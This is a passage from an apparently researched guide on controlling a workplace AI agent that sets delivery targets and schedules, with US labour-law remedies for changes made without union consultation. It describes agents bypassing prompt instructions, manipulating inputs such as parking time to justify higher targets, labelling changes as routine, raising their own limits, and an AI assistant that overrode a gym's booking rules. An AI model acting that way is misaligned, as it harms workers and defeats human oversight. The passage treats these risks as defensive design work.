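A company might prefer one simple trigger to six questions. The next table shows which of the six proposals each trigger would stop if used alone. The subject trigger stops any change to hours, workload or the criteria for choosing among workers. The size trigger stops any change of more than 3 per cent in a setting or in working time, and the consequence trigger stops any change that can lead to discipline or lost pay. The reversibility trigger stops anything the depot couldn't switch back the next day.

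| Proposal | Subject | Size | Consequence | Reversibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reorder stops | No | No | No | No |
| Raise the drivers' target | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raise the sorting target again | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Add customer ratings | Yes | No | If some shifts pay more | No |
| Move the start time | Yes | No | Yes, through lateness warnings | No |
| Avoid a closed road | Yes | No | No | No |

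The subject trigger works best. It stops all four proposals that need human review, but it also stops the detour and would stop every trivial adjustment to a target. It is closest to the American rule, which also begins with the subject. Its main weakness is that it depends on how the company has labelled its settings. If the parking time in a route forecast also feeds the drivers' target, the trigger will catch a change to it only if someone has noticed the connection and labelled the setting accordingly.

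The size trigger misses two of the four. It is appealing because applying it requires no knowledge of labour law, so a program can do it. It works well for an existing number that changes in small steps.

Workers care most about consequences, but a company can't predict those until it knows how people use a number. Software at the Postal Service projects how long a carrier's route should take each day. Under a settlement that NALC (2016) dates to 2007, those projections can't be the sole basis for corrective action. They also can't be the only thing that determines a carrier's daily workload, according to NALC's *Time-projection tools* (2020). The word "sole" leaves supervisors some room to use a projection alongside other evidence. A depot with a similar rule should therefore assume that its agent's forecasts can lead to discipline, unless it bars that use completely.

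A company can also base review triggers on what happens after a change. NALC describes a numerical one in the Postal Service's handbook. A carrier whose work is otherwise satisfactory can request a special route inspection if the route needs more than 30 minutes of overtime or help on at least three days a week for six weeks in a row. Managers must then count the mail and inspect the route within four weeks.

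This trigger works whatever caused the overload, even a change that nobody classified correctly, and workers can use it without waiting for a manager. But it is slow. By the time carriers qualify, their routes have needed more than nine hours of extra work, and the inspection may come a month later. A route that is badly overloaded only two days a week never qualifies. The depot could give its drivers a similar right as a backstop, perhaps after two weeks instead of six, while still checking proposals in advance.

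The reversibility trigger stops nothing at the depot, although guidance on AI agents emphasises reversibility. ASD recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. Its AI agent handles 60 per cent of requests alone, such as password resets, and staff audit a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

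Reversibility is a less useful test for work rules than for passwords, where a second reset corrects the first. The depot can lower the target from 19 back to 18 in a second, but the drivers have already worked harder for a week, and someone may have skipped a break. Under *Katz*, the employer may have broken the law as soon as it made the change. The company should use reversibility only to add caution, never to exempt a change from consultation.

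In August 2026, ASD (2026) discussed a news report about an incident in Australia in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. A depot agent that helps one driver swap shifts could likewise remove a colleague who was waiting for that shift, so it shouldn't be able to change anyone else's place in the queue.

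Dayos's question about whether human review is realistic is the hardest to apply to work rules and targets. It is a fair question about password resets, but an employer still has a duty to bargain even if its agent makes too many changes to discuss. If the depot can't review every adjustment to a target, it should negotiate a range for that target or slow the agent down.

### Who can write what

The procedure works only if the agent can't ignore it. IMDA advises companies to enforce approvals through controls in the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. At the depot, removing the agent's ability to write to the target field would be a much stronger control than telling it not to raise the target without permission.

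The depot can divide its settings into two groups. The agent can change the first group, which includes the order of stops and other settings that don't affect working conditions. It can read the second, protected group but not change it, and its proposals for those settings go into a queue. The protected group includes targets, scoring criteria, start times, warning lines and the periods over which the depot measures performance. It should also include any input to these, such as the number of seconds the route model allows for parking. Otherwise, the agent could cut the parking allowance from 40 seconds to 30 and so justify a higher target without changing the target itself.

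The detour range needs a narrow exception. The agent can add a detour of up to 15 minutes, and the system that stores the routes rejects anything longer. The limit therefore applies even if the agent miscalculates or someone rewrites its prompt.

A separate check should then classify each proposal, because an agent that earns credit for on-time deliveries has a reason to describe a change as routine. ASD recommends having a second agent compare new tasks with policy before the first one carries them out, but two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake. Ordinary code can do several parts of the check more reliably, such as looking up whether the contract fixes a term, comparing a value with a range and calculating the total effect since the last consultation. A model is most useful for finding a new rule in a rewritten formula or prompt, and it should send doubtful cases to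 a person.

The check should compare the old settings with the proposed ones and ignore the agent's description of the change. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has a comparable safeguard, according to IMDA. If a developer has approved a type of command for fetching documentation, and a later command looks similar but also writes an unexpected file, the software can ask for approval again. At the depot, permission to reorder stops shouldn't cover a change that also adds two stops.

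After a manager decides, someone has to release the change without giving the agent general access to the target. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, that works under a new authorisation each month. The human resources director specifies which employee records it may use and caps the total payment at base salaries plus a margin. The hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The depot could issue a similar permission after each decision. If the two sides agreed on 18.5 stops an hour for six weeks, the permission would allow that target for those dates and then expire.

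Only people should be able to edit the triggers. ASD likewise says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a system needs human approval. It also recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges. If the depot's agent could raise the limit from 3 per cent to 6, it could then raise the sorting target by 1 per cent three more times, to more than 525 parcels an hour, and would only have to give notice each time.

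Managers may also be tempted to loosen a trigger, particularly in December, so the depot should treat any loosening as a new rule and consult on it first. If the triggers are in the contract, loosening them needs the union's agreement. A manager can tighten a trigger alone, since this only sends more proposals to people.

A small depot may not be able to build all this, especially if it rents its software and the supplier offers only one level of access. It can get most of the protection by giving the agent read-only access to the system that holds the protected settings and having a person enter each approved change. With a few approved changes a week, this takes a few minutes.

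### Approving a change before anyone proposes it

Medical device regulators have had a similar problem with software that keeps changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed it in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes to a device's AI software along with the device itself. Once the FDA has authorised the device, the manufacturer can make each change the plan covers without a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr.

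According to Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers the December 2024 version, these plans can replace separate authorisations even for significant changes. The manufacturer must have described the change in advance, and the regulator must have reviewed it.

A delegated range can work the same way. Suppose the depot expects new vans with sliding doors next spring. It could agree with the union now that the target on a route may rise from 18 to 19 when its new van arrives, if a timing study shows that the doors save at least 11 seconds a stop. The higher target gives drivers about 10.5 seconds less per stop, which is less than the doors would save, so on average they wouldn't have to work faster. The agent could then raise the target by 5.6 per cent without further talks, even though the depot's general limit is 3 per cent.

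The comparison has limits. The FDA is independent of the manufacturers whose plans it reviews. If the depot's managers approve their own plan, the company has only given itself permission. Medical reviewers also ask whether a device will remain safe and effective, which is largely a technical question. But a timing study can't settle whether drivers or the company should benefit from the 11 seconds, so the two sides have to negotiate that.

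The letter carriers' contract is a more relevant model for a new formula that a company wants to install everywhere. Article 34, which USPS and NALC reproduce in their manual, requires work and time standards to be "fair, reasonable and equitable". Before changing any standard, the Postal Service must notify the union as far ahead as practicable. It must also test changes to national standards in one or more places first, with at least 15 days' notice of the test.

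If the Postal Service is satisfied with the test and wants to adopt the standard in the test cities, it gives another 30 days' notice. The two sides meet within ten days. If they haven't agreed five days after the meetings begin, the union can file a national grievance and take it to arbitration. Until the arbitrator rules, the Postal Service can't extend the standard beyond the test cities. If the arbitrator finds the standard's basic concepts unfair, the Postal Service can't use the standard until it has fixed them.

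The union can also run its own time study in the test cities for up to 150 days and examine the employer's data. The Postal Service has to postpone live use there during the first 90 of those days. The union has ten days to announce its study, so live use could begin 100 days after the notice instead of 30.

That would be absurd for one depot's December target, but reasonable for a formula that will govern thousands of people for years. A company could use a shorter version before it installs a new scoring formula in 50 depots. It might try the formula for two weeks on five volunteer routes, with no effect on pay or discipline, and let the union time the same routes. The union would then have its own measurements when bargaining began and wouldn't have to rely on the agent's forecast.

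### Eight requests a week

Suppose the depot's agent makes 400 proposals a week and eight of them (2 per cent) need consultation. If two managers and two representatives spent an hour on each, that would take 32 person-hours. If they covered all eight in one two-hour meeting, it would take eight person-hours and leave 15 minutes for each proposal.

The depot should group the proposals by the people they affect. Two changes may each look harmless, but if one adds 2 per cent more stops and the other gives the same drivers heavier parcels, the representatives need to see them together. Grouping can also reduce the number of decisions. Three of the eight proposals might make the same change to the target in different delivery areas, and one decision might cover all three.

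The representatives should still be able to answer each proposal separately. Otherwise, a company could hide an unpopular scoring rule in a package with a popular change to the rota. The two sides may choose to trade one for the other, as in ordinary bargaining, but the software shouldn't force the trade by offering a single button for the whole group.

Representatives also need time to ask drivers what they think. Under NALC's agreement, a joint committee on city delivery meets twice a year, exchanges agenda items 15 working days ahead and keeps written minutes. It also receives notice of proposed changes to the instructions for counting mail and adjusting routes. Twice a year would be far too seldom for the depot's proposals, but it would suit a review of the triggers themselves. For the weekly meeting, the depot could close the agenda on Tuesday, meet on Friday and hold late items until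 the following week. It should also allow only one open proposal for each setting, so that an hourly forecast can't fill the agenda with 24 versions of the same request.

IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short while making the risk clear, and letting people edit a complicated plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Both suggestions suit the weekly meeting. The representatives can read one page on each proposal and ask for the full forecast if they want it, and the manager can change 19 to 18.5 during the meeting.

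The count of eight proposals assumes that the check makes no mistakes. If it wrongly sent 5 per cent of the other 392 to consultation, the meeting would have about 20 more items, leaving roughly four minutes for each of the 28. Most of the agenda would then be false alarms, and people would soon stop reading it carefully. The manager's daily ruling on doubtful cases should remove many of these before Friday. The union should see what the manager removed, because a manager in a hurry could also remove a proposal that needs consultation.

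A change that makes a dangerous route safer shouldn't wait for the weekly meeting on Friday, and the depot can arrange a call the same day. Some proposals will need more than one meeting. If the two sides are still bargaining over the drivers' target when the meeting ends, the proposal goes on the next agenda and the target stays at 18.

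## Checking the triggers and undoing changes that slipped through

Some proposals that need consultation will still skip it. The depot's check might label a new scoring rule as routine, or a busy manager might clear a doubtful case too quickly. If nobody looks for these mistakes, the depot will probably learn of them from a grievance months later, when the changes are harder to undo.

### Four things to count

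The most direct measure is the share of released changes that should have gone to consultation. A manager and a union representative can review the same changes separately, seeing the old and new settings but not how the check classified them. If they disagree, the depot should treat the change as doubtful and add their eventual answer to the written procedure.

Reviewing the log won't uncover changes that were never entered in it, such as a supplier's update or a figure someone typed in by hand. The depot should also look for shifts in workload, bonuses or discipline that no proposal explains, such as the fall in bonuses at the Hilton Anchorage. Small shifts may be due to chance. If a depot averages four warnings a month and each arises independently, it will issue six or more in about one month in five, but ten or more in fewer than one month in a hundred. The depot should therefore look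 for an explanation if it issues ten warnings in a month.

Time to decision is harder to interpret. Long waits tempt managers to go around the procedure, but a manager who approves a ten-page proposal in two minutes hasn't read it. The depot should also compare waiting times by type of proposal. If proposals to raise targets are answered in three days and requests for lighter routes take three weeks, the overall average will hide the problem.

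The last measure is the share of proposals that consultation changes. If the depot consults on 104 proposals in a quarter and changes none, the meetings are probably a formality. A high share doesn't prove success, because a manager could ask for 20 stops an hour intending to settle at 19. The record should include the agent's original proposal and the fact or objection that led to each change.

### Why a clean sample proves little

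In a 13-week quarter, the depot releases about 5,096 changes without consultation, or 392 a week. Two reviewers check 50 at random and find no mistakes. If 1 per cent of the releases were wrong, or about 51, a sample of 50 would have about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing them all. Even if 5.8 per cent were wrong, a sample of 50 would still contain no mistakes one time in 20. That rate would mean almost 300 mistakes, nearly three times the number of proposals the depot sent to consultation.

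The reviewers would need about 300 clean results to show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 per cent were wrong. At five minutes each, that would take each reviewer 25 hours. They can use their time better by dividing the log by type of change. If only 20 of the week's releases affect targets, scores, hours or discipline, they can check all 20 in 100 minutes. They should still sample the reordered stops and other routine changes, because a mislabelled setting would be among them. Software that the agent can't control should draw the sample after the changes have gone through.

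One mistake in a sample of 50 would suggest about 100 in the quarter, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about three to more than 500. The depot should find out why the check failed and search the whole log for changes with the same cause. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the depot could test them by mixing in ten old proposals that clearly needed consultation. If they miss three, finding no mistakes even in a sample of 300 is weaker evidence than it looks.

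### What the Board can order

When an audit finds an unlawful change, the company can correct it without waiting for a charge. The Board's remedies are a good guide to a full correction. Section 10(c) of the Act lets the Board order an employer to stop a violation and to take "affirmative action", including reinstating people with or without back pay. For a unilateral change, the Board usually orders the employer to bargain, cancel the new rule, restore the old terms and repay lost earnings. If the employer disciplined people under the new rule, it may also have to withdraw the discipline, as the Phoenix warehouse did.

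The process is slow. According to the NLRB's *Brief for the Federal Respondent* (2026), the Board first issues a general order and leaves the detailed amounts to a later compliance stage. The employer faces no penalty for disobeying the order until a federal appeals court affirms it.

The Board often orders an employer to cancel a change only if the union asks, as it did at GE Appliances, since workers may want to keep a pay rise or a better shift. But the Tenth Circuit limited such orders in a case about Coreslab Structures, which had left employees who did not pay union dues out of the pension fund and offered them a profit-sharing plan instead, without bargaining. According to a case summary by the NLRB (2026), the court found that the Board couldn't make the company keep the plan until the union asked to cancel it, because that dictated the terms of the parties' contract, and that the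 two sides had to bargain over the plan.

The court also rejected the Board's order to pay the missing pension contributions and profit-sharing benefits without deducting what employees had received from the other plan. By the same reasoning, a driver who lost $500 from one bonus but gained $300 from its unlawful replacement would probably be owed $200.

These limits matter for an automatic rollback. If an agent has unlawfully raised the target, the depot should restore the old one immediately and tell the union. But rolling back an unlawful raise in weekend pay would cut workers' pay without asking them, so the depot should stop the agent from making further changes and talk to the union before reversing the raise.

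### Six months to file

Section 10(b) of the Act generally gives a union six months to file a charge and serve it on the employer. The six months start when the union has clear and unequivocal notice of the violation, or would have had it with reasonable care. If an agent quietly changes a scoring weight in January and the union can't reasonably discover the change until a driver's review in September, the union can probably still file. If the company reported the new weight in January, a charge in September would probably be too late.

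A series of small changes could leave the union with only a partial remedy. Suppose an agent raises a target of 100 by 1 per cent a week for 40 weeks, reporting each step, and the union files a charge in the last week. The first 14 steps may be too old to challenge. An order limited to the later steps would restore the target to about 115 instead of 100. The union could argue that the steps were a single course of conduct, but it would be unwise to rely on this. A joint audit every three months would leave the union time to file.

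The company also has a reason to send clear notices, because they start the six-month period for filing a charge. It should keep its logs for much longer than six months, since it may have to answer a charge about a change that the union discovered late.

### The dispute over wider losses

Back pay covers what the employer withheld, but losing income can cause other costs. The Board addressed those costs in a December 2022 case against Thryv, a marketing company that sold Yellow Pages advertising. CDF Labor Law's *What To Know As Rulings Limit NLRB's Expanded Remedies* explains that the company had presented layoffs in Northern California to the union as already decided. The Board said it would order employers to compensate workers for all "direct or foreseeable pecuniary harms", which could include medical bills and credit card debt. NLRB's *Board Rules Remedies Must Compensate Employees*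 called this a clarification, while CDF Labor Law called it a break with long-standing precedent. The Fifth Circuit later refused to enforce the order against Thryv, on other grounds.

Appeals courts disagree about whether the Board has this power. The Third, Fifth and Sixth Circuits, which include Pennsylvania, Texas and Ohio, have rejected the wider remedy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *No Clear Relief* (2025) quotes the reasoning that an award "cannot exceed what the employer unlawfully withheld". The Ninth Circuit, which includes California and Alaska, upheld the remedy in 2025 for building engineers whom Macy's had locked out after a strike. According to an online summary by Hall Approved, the court agreed that the Board can't award "consequential damages", but left the losses Macy's must cover to be worked out at the compliance stage.

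Two other appeals courts' rulings are less informative. In May 2025, the Tenth Circuit avoided a definite answer but let a wider award stand (Bloomberg Law's *Tenth Circuit Skirts NLRB Thryv Remedies in Hallmark Film Case* (2025)). In August 2026, another court required a cleaning contractor to cover fired janitors' job-search costs because it had never properly objected before the Board (HCAMag's *Preferred Building Services must cover fired janitors' job-search costs* (2026)). An employer that wants to contest such an award in court therefore has to object before the Board first.

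Supporters of the remedy can point to the wording of Section 10(c), which mentions reinstatement and back pay as examples of what the Board may order. *The NLRB's Authority to Make Workers Whole* (2026), a student note in the *Fordham Law Review*, also concludes that the remedy is lawful. The main objection is that compensation for wider losses resembles ordinary damages, for which the Constitution may require a jury. The Ninth Circuit answered that the aim is only to restore the earlier position. Macy's argues in its *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2026) that virtually all remedies have that aim. This is a strong point because the court's answer then does little to distinguish the Board's awards from damages.

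The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the Macy's case on 15 June 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Top US Court Turns Aside Macy's Case on Expanded NLRB Remedies*, 2026). The government had asked it to send the case back so the National Labor Relations Board could reconsider. In January, the Board's two Republican members had seen "no need at this time" to review the *Thryv* precedent, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Majority Will Wait to Review Biden-era Ruling on Remedies* (2026). In August they gained the third vote that is customarily needed to overturn precedent, and Taft lists *Thryv* among the decisions most likely to be overturned.

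The dispute affects only part of what a depot would owe. If a driver loses a $40 weekly bonus for 20 weeks and pays a $35 late fee on a car loan as a result, the $800 in bonuses is ordinary back pay in any court. Whether the driver can also recover the $35 depends on which court hears the case and whether the Board keeps *Thryv*.

### A lost chance to bargain

A union may also lose a deal it could have made. In 1970 the NLRB decided in *Ex-Cell-O* that it would not order compensation for that loss when an employer refuses to bargain in order to challenge the union's certification in court. It reconsidered the question in *Longmont United Hospital* (2026). Nurses at the Colorado hospital had voted for a union in July 2021, but a court did not require the hospital to bargain until June 2023.

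On 26 February 2026, the Board voted two to one not to overrule *Ex-Cell-O*. The majority said damages would penalise an employer for using its right to appeal, because it can get a court to review a certification only by refusing to bargain. They also thought nobody could know what the two sides would have agreed. David Prouty, dissenting, would have let the Board's General Counsel prove the loss with evidence such as pay at the employer's other unionised sites. His method works where close comparisons exist, but would work much less well for a first contract covering a new kind of AI agent.

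The decision doesn't protect an employer that changes work rules during such an appeal. The majority noted that an employer has to refuse to bargain to get a court's review, but doesn't have to make unilateral changes. If a warehouse's agent raises targets while the company is challenging its union's certification, and the company loses the challenge, the usual remedies for a unilateral change can still apply.

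Those remedies have a similar gap. Suppose the pickers' union would have accepted a target of 104 for an extra 25 cents an hour. If the company imposes 108 without asking, the Board can restore the old target of 100 and order back pay, but it is unlikely to award the 25 cents. It can order the two sides to bargain, but the December rush that gave the union its leverage may have passed by then.

### Reversing the change in software

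Each legal remedy requires changes in several systems, and the agent should not be able to write to any of those systems until a person has finished making the changes.

| Remedy | Technical task | Mistake to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restore the old terms | Reload the last consulted setting, with its formula, inputs and model version | Restoring last week's value, which may also be unlawful |
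| Repay losses | Recalculate scores and bonuses under the old rule from the stored records | Overwriting the records needed to check the result |
| Remove discipline | Withdraw the warnings and any later penalties that relied on them | Deleting a warning but leaving its effect on a score |
| Bargain | Lock the setting until a person records the outcome | Letting the agent make the same change again the next day |

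Some changes can't be fully reversed. The Board told the Hilton Anchorage to undo the changes to working conditions "to the full degree practicable". The hotel could do this by adjusting the workload instead of putting the bathtubs back. If a renovated room takes three more minutes, as assumed earlier, a quota of about 15 rooms would come close to the old amount of work. Similarly, a warehouse that has already rebuilt its shelves can lower the picking target to allow for the new layout.

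The Anchorage order also covered lost bonuses. Suppose a housekeeper used to clean two rooms above her quota every shift, earning a $4.95 bonus for each, and earned no bonuses after the renovation. Over 200 shifts, she would have lost 2 × $4.95 × 200, or $1,980, before interest. If she had cleaned one bonus room on 30 of those shifts, the company would subtract $148.50 and owe her $1,831.50. The company needs daily records for this calculation because a monthly average might not show which shifts she worked in renovated rooms.

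Withdrawing discipline can affect later penalties. Suppose a depot warned a driver in March for missing an unlawful target and again in May for lateness, then suspended him because he had two warnings. Without the March warning, the lateness would have been his first offence, so the depot should withdraw the suspension and pay him for the lost days. It also has to retract any automatic messages that threatened discipline under the unlawful target. The D.C. Circuit explained in the Anchorage case that such a threat is a separate violation, even if the company punishes no one.

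A model trained during the unlawful period may still reflect a change after the company has restored the setting. Suppose the depot's target was 18 stops an hour for 40 weeks and was then unlawfully raised to 19 for ten weeks. Drivers met both targets, and a simple forecasting model averages all 50 weeks to predict that they can make 18.2 stops an hour. If the agent loads routes from this forecast after the target returns to 18, 60 drivers working 7.5 hours each will get a total of 8,190 stops a day instead of 8,100, which is 90 extra stops.

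The safest fix is to restore the model from before the change, or retrain it without the ten weeks of data. The depot can then run both versions on the same past weeks to confirm that the extra stops are gone. It should move the excluded data to a locked archive instead of deleting it, since it may need the records to calculate back pay. If a supplier trained the model on many customers' data and can't remove one depot's share, the depot should stop using the forecast to set workloads until it can correct the output.

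It is unclear whether the Board could require any of this. The traditional goal, which Prouty quoted in *Longmont*, is to restore the situation "as nearly as possible" to what it would have been without the violation. A forecast that still adds stops doesn't meet that goal. But an employer could reasonably argue that retraining is excessive if a simple adjustment would correct the forecast.

### Harms that can't be reversed

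Back pay may do nothing for people whose wages never fell. A picking target of 108 adds 36 minutes of work to each shift, or 12 hours over 20 shifts, without adding any paid time. An ordinary order for lost earnings might give a picker nothing for that work because her hourly wage didn't change. The company also can't undo a sore shoulder or give back an evening at home lost to a late schedule change.

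Delay also makes some losses permanent. Six years passed between the start of the Anchorage renovation and the appeals court's ruling. A housekeeper who quit in the first year because of the pain could have built a career elsewhere by then, and an offer of her old job would not undo the injury.

A company should therefore consult before an agent increases the pace of work, assigns heavier loads, shortens rest or changes people's hours. It should also consult before an agent starts any new monitoring of individuals. An agent that starts timing the pauses between scans may reveal that a picker is pregnant or ill, and her manager will still know after the data is deleted.
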